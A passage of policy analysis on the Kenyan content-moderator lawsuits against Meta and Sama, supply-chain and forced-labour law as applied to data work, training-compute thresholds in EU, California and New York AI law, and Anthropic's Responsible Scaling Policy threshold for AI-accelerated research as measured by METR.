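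Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to pause the dismissed moderators' case in the meantime (The Eastleigh Voice, *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*). Rulings due on 12 February 2026 were delayed (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). By April the court had cleared the way for substantive hearings but had not set a date (Capital FM, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). In November The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

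The amount at stake is unclear. The Associated Press reported, in an article reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that the dismissed moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. But Nothias writes that a fund of 1.6 billion was sought in a different case, over hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, so the reported figure may belong to that case.

That third case shows why the location of the work matters. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed in December 2022. Sama stopped the work three months later. If the petitioners had waited until the following summer, Meta would have had a stronger argument that it had no operations in Kenya. A company that leaves a country may avoid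 some future lawsuits there, although it can't escape those already under way.

### The move to Ghana and the end of Sama's contract

Shobhit S. and Sanjay state that Meta moved moderation to Ghana, citing an article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They add that labour practices there remained similar. In April 2025 the Bureau and the Guardian reported that about 150 moderators were working for Majorel in Accra, and that some described depression and self-harm. Majorel's owner, Teleperformance, said it provided licensed psychologists. The timing is consistent with an attempt to escape the Kenyan courts, but Meta could also have moved for ordinary commercial reasons.

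Sama kept other work for Meta, including preparing data for AI, until spring 2026. On 16 April, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Meta had ended this contract too and that Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep it. In August, 30 former workers sued both companies. Muthoni reports that they say they labelled sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, and helped train AI on video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. They are seeking 100 million shillings (roughly $780,000) each.

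*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by the labour rights group Equidem, accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harms. Ending a contract with a bad supplier leaves workers without jobs and does nothing for those who are already ill, even though it can look like a firm response.

Stronger labour laws don't necessarily protect data workers from mass layoffs. In 2025 Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona when its moderation contract with Meta ended. A minority union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, calling them retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the laid-off workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package, so the workers at least had organisations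 that could negotiate for them before the layoffs.

### Where a redline could have gone

The lawsuits allege several different wrongs, and each would require different evidence.

| Possible breach | Useful evidence | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the nature of the job from applicants | Advertisements, interview notes, contracts | Applicants, Sama |
| Excessive exposure to disturbing content | Shift schedules, software logs | Sama, probably Meta |
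| Inadequate psychological care | Insurance policies, appointment records | Sama, insurers |
| Psychological injury | Clinical examinations | Workers, psychiatrists |
| Punishing workers who organise | Managers' messages, hiring instructions | Sama, Majorel, Meta |

Injury is the worst basis for a redline, because a company crosses it only after a worker has become ill. Punishing workers for organising is a serious wrong, but it is difficult to prove because the company can give a commercial reason for ending a contract. Misleading recruitment is much easier to check, since an official could read the job advertisement and see whether it mentioned graphic violence.

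Limits on exposure would probably protect workers best. Documents from the August 2026 lawsuit show how an inspector might apply them. One worker's schedule had seven hours of work, with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. By January 2026, working time had risen to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break had fallen to 30 minutes. These figures don't show how much of the day was spent on disturbing material. Meta could probably have recorded what each worker viewed and for how long, since Nothias writes that moderators used Facebook's own program.

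Kenya's occupational safety directorate is the obvious monitor, and the dismissed moderators named its director in their case. It could have inspected a Nairobi office without help from a foreign regulator. Workers could have alerted it, but their contracts discouraged them. The August petitioners say they signed non-disclosure agreements with no end date and an exit form that required them to stay silent for five years. In March 2026 a Sama manager told staff not to answer journalists' questions. A redline on working conditions would need an exception to such agreements, so that a moderator could show an inspector a schedule without risking a lawsuit.

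Unions could also watch for breaches. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed a union in Kenya. Such a union can compare conditions across several companies' contracts, which an individual moderator can't do.

The consequence of crossing a redline is harder to choose. If an inspector had closed Sama's office, the moderators would have lost their jobs and Meta could have hired another contractor. A fine on Sama would have been milder, but Sama might not have been able to afford both the fine and more counselling at the price Meta paid. The New Delhi brief instead proposes barring the AI system that depends on the work. It isn't obvious which system that would be for the original moderators, because they mainly kept a social network free of banned material, even if Meta also used their decisions to train automatic filters.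 The link is clearer in the August case, where a regulator could suspend the AI features of the smart glasses until Meta proved that the people labelling the video had proper protection.

### Liability for the lead firm

A legislature could avoid the long dispute over who employed the moderators by adopting the joint and several liability that the New Delhi brief proposes. Meta would then be liable even if Sama was the only employer. Workers would still have to prove the violation, but not that Meta controlled their daily work.

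Kenyan law may already go some way towards holding companies liable for harm caused by outsourced work. Mutemi cited a 2005 Court of Appeal decision, *C.P.C Industrial Products v Kosgei*, to argue that a company can't escape liability for such harm if it assigns and supervises the work. The judges who heard Meta's appeal didn't rule on the argument. Even if Mutemi wins, courts would still have to decide in each case whether the lead firm had assigned and supervised the work, and the firm could try to avoid liability by leaving supervision to the contractor.

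Under joint liability, a lead firm may have to pay for misconduct it didn't know about and is hardly to blame for, such as a contractor's manager secretly destroying counselling records. That is a fair objection, but the lead firm can choose its suppliers, inspect them, require them to carry insurance, and sue a contractor to recover what it paid. An injured moderator has none of these options. The rule also gives lead firms a reason to question unusually low bids, since a contractor that saves money on counselling may later cost them more in damages.

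A due diligence law is less strict. It requires companies to look for abuses in their value chains and take reasonable steps to prevent and remedy them, so a company can comply even if one of its suppliers commits an abuse. Under such a law, Meta's knowledge and conduct in the Kenyan case would matter more than which company employed the moderators. A court would ask whether Meta checked how long moderators watched disturbing videos, whether the price it paid and the deadlines it set left room for breaks, and what it did after Motaung's complaint.

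The EU adopted such a law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024 but cut it back before it took effect. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A revision that lawmakers agreed in December 2025 raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Foreign companies are now covered if their turnover inside the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, as Meta's easily does. The revision also postponed companies' obligations to July 2029, capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and removed the common EU rule on liability for damages, so victims must rely on national law.

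What remains of the directive could still matter for data work, including moderation and labelling, because it covers suppliers that help a company provide services as well as those that help make goods. A company with €150 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €4.5 billion. But the size threshold counts only a company's own workforce, so it is badly suited to an industry that outsources so much of its labour. A European AI developer with 800 employees would be exempt even if its contractors employed 10,000 annotators.

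The revision also removed the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort, leaving companies to suspend it instead. This weakens the pressure on suppliers, but it might help workers in cases like Sama's, because a suspension gives the contractor a chance to fix the problem and resume work, while a termination usually ends the jobs.

### Bans on goods made with forced labour

An import ban puts the burden on whoever wants to sell the product. Since 1930, the United States has prohibited imports made with forced labour, but customs officers needed evidence about each supplier before they could block its goods. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, shifts the burden of proof to importers for goods connected to Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have placed Uyghurs and other minorities in state-run labour programmes.

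The process starts when customs officers stop a shipment they think contains material from Xinjiang or from a company on a government list. The law presumes that such goods were made with forced labour, however small the Xinjiang component. The importer has two ways to get the shipment released. It can show that the goods have no connection to the region or to a listed company, usually with purchase records for every stage back to the raw material. Or it can accept the connection and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work. Importers rarely attempt the second option because independent auditors can't speak freely with workers in Xinjiang.

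By August 2025, US customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion under the law and refused entry to thousands of them. This shows that the law is enforceable, but the figures don't measure how many people escaped forced labour, because a factory can send its Xinjiang cotton to another country and keep cotton from elsewhere for American customers.

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation will apply from 14 December 2027. It bans products made with forced labour from sale in the EU and from export, whether the work took place inside or outside the EU. The European Commission will investigate suspected forced labour abroad, and national authorities will investigate cases in their own countries. If they find forced labour, they can order the company to withdraw the product and dispose of it. Unlike the American law, the regulation does not presume guilt for any region, so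 the authorities must establish the violation. If a company or government refuses to cooperate, they can rely on whatever evidence is available.

Both laws use a much stricter test than the brief's baselines. Forced labour means work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not offered to do voluntarily. A moderator who developed severe depression would fall outside this definition if they knew about the videos and could resign freely, however poor the counselling. The Kenyan petitioners allege coercion, including deceptive recruitment, and a migrant whose permit depends on one employer may be unable to leave safely. But the courts haven't decided whether any of this was forced labour. A government that relied only on an import ban would leave most badly treated data workers without protection.

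### Models delivered over the internet

Even proven forced labour in data work might not be enough to block an AI model. The American ban on goods made with forced labour applies to imports, and a user in Chicago who sends a question to a server in Virginia imports nothing. If the model runs in another country, the answer crosses the border as data, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital files for dental aligners, a federal appeals court held that the "articles" covered by another section of the same 1930 tariff law were material things, not electronic transmissions. The ruling doesn't directly settle what the forced labour ban covers, but it makes it difficult to argue that the ban extends to data.

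European law is slightly more open to treating an AI model as a product. The Forced Labour Regulation defines a product as an item that can be valued in money and form the subject of a commercial transaction. The EU's Court of Justice used nearly the same words in *The Software Incubator* (2021), when it ruled that software supplied by download with a permanent licence counted as goods under a law on sales agents. A company that sells a permanent copy of a model might therefore be selling a product. A monthly subscription to a chatbot looks much more like a service, because the customer never receives the model. If courts accepted that distinction, a developer could avoid the ban by keeping the model on its own servers, as most leading developers already do.

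Physical products that contain AI are a middle case. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, for example, are clearly goods. Suppose a court found that workers in Nairobi had labelled video for them under threat of punishment. If the factory installed the resulting model in the glasses, a regulator could reasonably argue that forced labour contributed to their production. If the glasses only send video to a model in a data centre, Meta could answer that the labelling improved a separate online service, even though the workers' treatment would be the same.

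Import bans can reach AI hardware more easily than data work. Customs officers can stop a server because a metal in one of its components came from Xinjiang, whether or not its owner will use it for AI. They can also test where some materials came from. Isotopes in cotton, for example, give clues about where it grew. A data label, such as one marking an image as violent, contains no comparable trace of the worker who wrote it.

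A ban that covers online models would therefore need to name services explicitly and apply to whoever offers them in the country. The American presumption could be a useful model for the burden of proof, but applying it to anything from Kenya would be far too broad, because it would punish careful contractors along with abusive ones. It might be better to apply the presumption when an inspectorate has found a contractor in serious breach, or when a contractor has refused to let inspectors interview workers privately. The developer could then keep its service on the market by proving that the contractor had corrected the problem.

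### The planned standard on platform work

Many data workers, unlike those in Sama's offices, take small labelling jobs from websites that classify them as self-employed, so ordinary employment law may not protect them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, has been working on rules for this kind of work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that the rules should be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026.

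The 2025 draft covers people who work through digital platforms, including those who work entirely online and those without an employment contract. A freelancer who labels medical images on a crowdwork site would almost certainly qualify. Sama's moderators probably would not, because they had contracts with an outsourcing company that assigned them office shifts. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and each must enforce it through its own law. It could set a common baseline for crowdworkers, but it would not give a foreign regulator grounds to block a model.

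### The risk to jobs

The loss of 1,108 jobs at Sama helps explain why a government might hesitate to impose strict rules. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing work, has effectively taken Meta's side. Some moderators also valued the job. The Citizen reports that they came from poor backgrounds and needed the money, and that they thought it important to keep toxic material away from children and to spare families from finding images of dead relatives online.

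Labour in Kenya would remain cheap for companies even if the law protected moderators better. If a law limited disturbing content to half of each paid shift, with no other moderation work in the remaining hours, the wage cost of an hour of reviewing would double from the moderators' figure of $2.20 to $4.40. That is less than a quarter of the $18 an hour that moderators reportedly earn elsewhere, though counselling and supervision would add to the cost.

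The company might still move to a neighbouring country that allowed full shifts at $2.20. The concern about jobs is strongest in this case. A liability rule in the lead firm's home country or largest markets would reduce the savings from moving, much as a redline on deployment would.

Legislators could also make a sudden exit more expensive, for example by requiring a lead firm to fund six months' wages when it ends a large data-work contract. For 1,108 people earning $2.20 an hour for a 45-hour week, this would cost about $2.9 million. Meta could easily afford that, so the requirement wouldn't stop it from leaving. But workers would have half a year to find other jobs, and they could report dangerous conditions with less fear of suddenly losing their entire income.

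## Training compute thresholds in AI law

The labour rules proposed for AI rarely contain a number, but the EU, California and New York have each set a legal threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Developers of models above these thresholds take on extra safety duties.

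### What the figures trigger

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
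| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | For large developers, publish safety protocols | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

If a company's model meets the EU threshold, or the company expects it to, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. It must also explain how it estimated the model's training compute. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

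California adds a test of company size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and have to provide only the basic report and notice of any critical incidents, however dangerous the model was.

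New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the law closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). They keep the 10²⁶ figure and define large developers by the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

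None of these laws forbids a developer to cross the threshold, but some proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁵, the same threshold above which the EU requires risk assessments.

### How to estimate training compute

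The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

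A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. It would need ten times as many tokens to reach 10²⁶. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token needs half as much computation per token as the 100-billion-parameter model, despite being ten times larger.

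A second way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 10,000 processors that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs at 40 percent of that speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If each processor costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. An inspector who found that a company had spent $140 million on such processors for a single run would have good reason to doubt a reported total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

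### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before training starts, a developer can work out how much computing power the run will use, because it has to plan the size of the model, the data and the hardware. A law based on computing power can therefore apply earlier than one based on capability tests, which need a model to test. SB 53, for example, covers anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

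With a compute threshold, legislators also don't have to predict what people will do with a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) points out that such models have so many uses that the features they share tend to be technical, such as size and computation. Those features are easy to define and measure, and a regulator can apply the same threshold to every company.

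A developer's reported training compute is hard to check in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the former US reporting rules established an independent technical way to verify what developers report, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 but rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred a language model's compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large model from a small one, but not to show that a company is lying about a model close to the threshold.

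### How the number loses its meaning

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, was one of the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the threshold. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50 times the threshold. The threshold now covers many models well behind the frontier.

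Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2028, which does not exceed the EU's threshold. Newer models also don't always use more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training. Total training compute may not have fallen as far, since pretraining excludes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

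Distillation is another way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this by counting the computation that went into the original model toward the distilled model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. But a rival company that collects the answers through a public chatbot may not know how much computation went into the original. New York's earlier text made that calculation unnecessary by covering any model distilled from a frontier model. California's definition has no such clause.

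Developers can also get more out of a model by using more computation when it runs. A system that writes a hundred solutions to a problem and submits the best one will often beat a system that writes only one, even if both used the same amount of computation in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level. *Beyond Training* found that none of the compute-threshold rules it compared imposes duties based on computation at the time of use.

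Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as training. A developer might use 8 × 10²⁴ operations for its main run, 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10²⁴ to run a different model that writes practice problems, after abandoning an earlier attempt that used 3 × 10²⁴. Its total is 8, 9, 10.5 or 13.5 × 10²⁴, depending on what it includes, and only the last two exceed the EU's threshold. California's law settles part of this by including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

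Compute thresholds cause similar problems when one company modifies another's model. Draft EU guidelines, as Pinsent Masons described them, would have presumed that a company became the provider of a systemic-risk model if it used more than a third of 10²⁵ operations to modify one. The EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large, and a company could add a dangerous skill with far less compute.

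### How many models exceed each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's slightly later list has 33 models above 10²⁵, plus 22 that it thinks are below but can't confidently rule out. Even with a clear threshold, a regulator might not know whom it covers.

The totals for late 2026 are almost certainly much higher. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

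*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. On those figures, raising the EU's threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models it covers. The higher threshold would also soon be outdated. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the most advanced language models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase offsets roughly 17 months of growth.

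A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But a company planning a training run can't know how large its rivals' runs will be, so a relative threshold wouldn't provide the advance warning that makes compute an attractive measure.

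### Overriding and revising the number

The EU can make exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption, much as a company can contest the user counts used to identify gatekeepers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities shouldn't be enough by themselves, since an advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. If regulators accepted that reading, debate would shift from the threshold toward safeguards.

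Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is much quicker to pass than a new law. In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, although the EU had just amended other parts of the Act.

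California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold. In the EU, an agency can change the threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so. A regulator with both that power and a deadline would be less likely to leave an old threshold in place.

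Revision is also difficult because the threshold could reasonably go up or down. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should rise as developers use more computation. But if the purpose is to identify models above a certain level of danger, it should fall as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach that level. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be no safer in 2028 when better models exist. California's review is meant to keep up with the frontier, yet in the same law the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU's reference to the "state of the art" also points towards a higher threshold, but the EU lists algorithmic improvement as a reason for revision, which could justify a lower one.

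### Sparing use or first filter

Wang and Barocas think regulators should generally target the uses and effects of AI and treat technical proxies as a last resort. They would allow a proxy only if rules that don't depend on the technology are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. One of their concerns is that companies will redesign products to fall outside a rule's technical definition. Their example is EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular technique for altering DNA. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

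They also worry that a compute threshold would cover harmless systems such as large climate models while missing misinformation bots that take little compute to train. The concern about climate models barely applies to the current laws, because the EU and California apply their thresholds only to general-purpose models. The concern about misinformation bots is harder to answer, although they probably call for a different law.

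Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is an imperfect proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 draws on, describes a threshold as a simple rule for deciding who gets more scrutiny, and warns that it favours whatever regulators can measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of, so regulators need an objective trigger that doesn't depend on those tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that a threshold can prompt an audit before training begins while leaving low-risk projects alone.

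The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wang and Barocas accept that rules based on technical features may be justified for catastrophic risks, which are the risks SB 53 addresses. Compute seems defensible as a first filter because the consequences of a mistake are fairly minor. The developer of a harmless model just above 10²⁵ has to do some evaluations and paperwork. A ban at the same threshold would force the developer to abandon the model, and the evidence linking that threshold to danger is far too weak to justify that.

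### Compute and limits on production

These laws limit compute, an input to production, for the sake of the finished model's safety. Compute would be a poor proxy for most of the conditions that the New Delhi brief is meant to protect. For example, if each of the 10,000 processors in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 29-day run uses about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. Processors twice as energy-efficient would use half as much electricity for the same number of operations. A government that wants to limit energy use should measure electricity consumption directly.

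Market concentration depends less on the size of one training run than on who owns the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A threshold on a company's share of that total would measure something close to market concentration.

Redlines on labour will probably need proxies, because a regulator can't observe psychological harm as it happens. Suppose a law limits moderators to two hours of disturbing video a day. Legislators should state that the limit exists to prevent lasting psychological injury, and require periodic clinical examinations of moderators who work within it. If many of them still become ill, the limit is too high, or hours are the wrong thing to count. The law should then require the inspectorate to lower or replace the limit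 by a fixed date. The inspectorate should also check how contractors label videos, because the easiest way to comply would be to relabel violent videos as ordinary ones.

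## Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI progress can speed up without any extra training compute, and a compute threshold would miss the change. AI itself could cause this, because models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The company meets the threshold when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

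This is a condition of production because it concerns how a developer makes its models rather than what the models do for customers. Anthropic chose the threshold, measures how close it is to crossing it, and decides what to do if it does. No government decides when the company has crossed it, unlike with Ireland's grid rules.

The danger is that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

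### How the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the commitment with which the policy began in September 2023. The company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This redline required Anthropic to wait if its safeguards weren't ready, although Anthropic also judged which risks were acceptable.

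In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", identifying the most pressing risks from models with harmful goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and reaching it would also require stronger security.

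Anthropic defined the higher level using effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It estimated past growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements after the main training run. This gives about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such growth is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Anthropic would reach the higher level if it observed or projected a 1,000-fold increase within a single year. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and a factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550.

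Anthropic first had difficulty assessing the lower level. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that level, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. An unofficial summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, notes that the new version dropped the 2023 commitment to pause. Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

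The order of events looks bad, but it doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic had reported the same difficulty with an earlier model, and a complete rewrite probably took longer than two weeks. Still, the company removed the most demanding consequence of crossing the threshold just as it was becoming less able to show that it hadn't crossed it.

Version 3.0 relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic must publish risk reports that quantify the risk across its deployed models, and "roadmaps" with detailed safety goals. These duties apply whether or not the threshold has been crossed. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, so a pause is optional even after the threshold is crossed.

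### What has to double

Under version 3.0, the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to the capabilities of AI or to the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 clarified that it refers to capabilities.

Researchers' productivity and the pace of model improvement can rise by very different amounts. Suppose AI lets researchers design twice as many experiments, but the company has no more processors on which to run them. The models might then improve only 20 percent faster, and under Anthropic's definition the company would still be far from the threshold. This definition is reasonable if the danger comes from rapidly improving models, but it means that AI could take over much of the research before anyone declares that the threshold has been crossed.

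Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to compare one year's assessment with the next, even when they clarify the wording.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, made the most thorough outside measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used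 Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR's access was unusual but incomplete. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It depended largely on data the company supplied.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR's central estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. The estimate varies considerably with the choice of data and method.

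| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. An outsider without access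 to the company's internal scores could therefore miss that the threshold had been crossed.

METR's overall judgement compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. These include making code run faster, but not deciding which research idea deserves a year of work. METR acknowledged that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. Two weeks later, METR staff found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, which is a serious problem for any threshold that depends on them.

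### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain and that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

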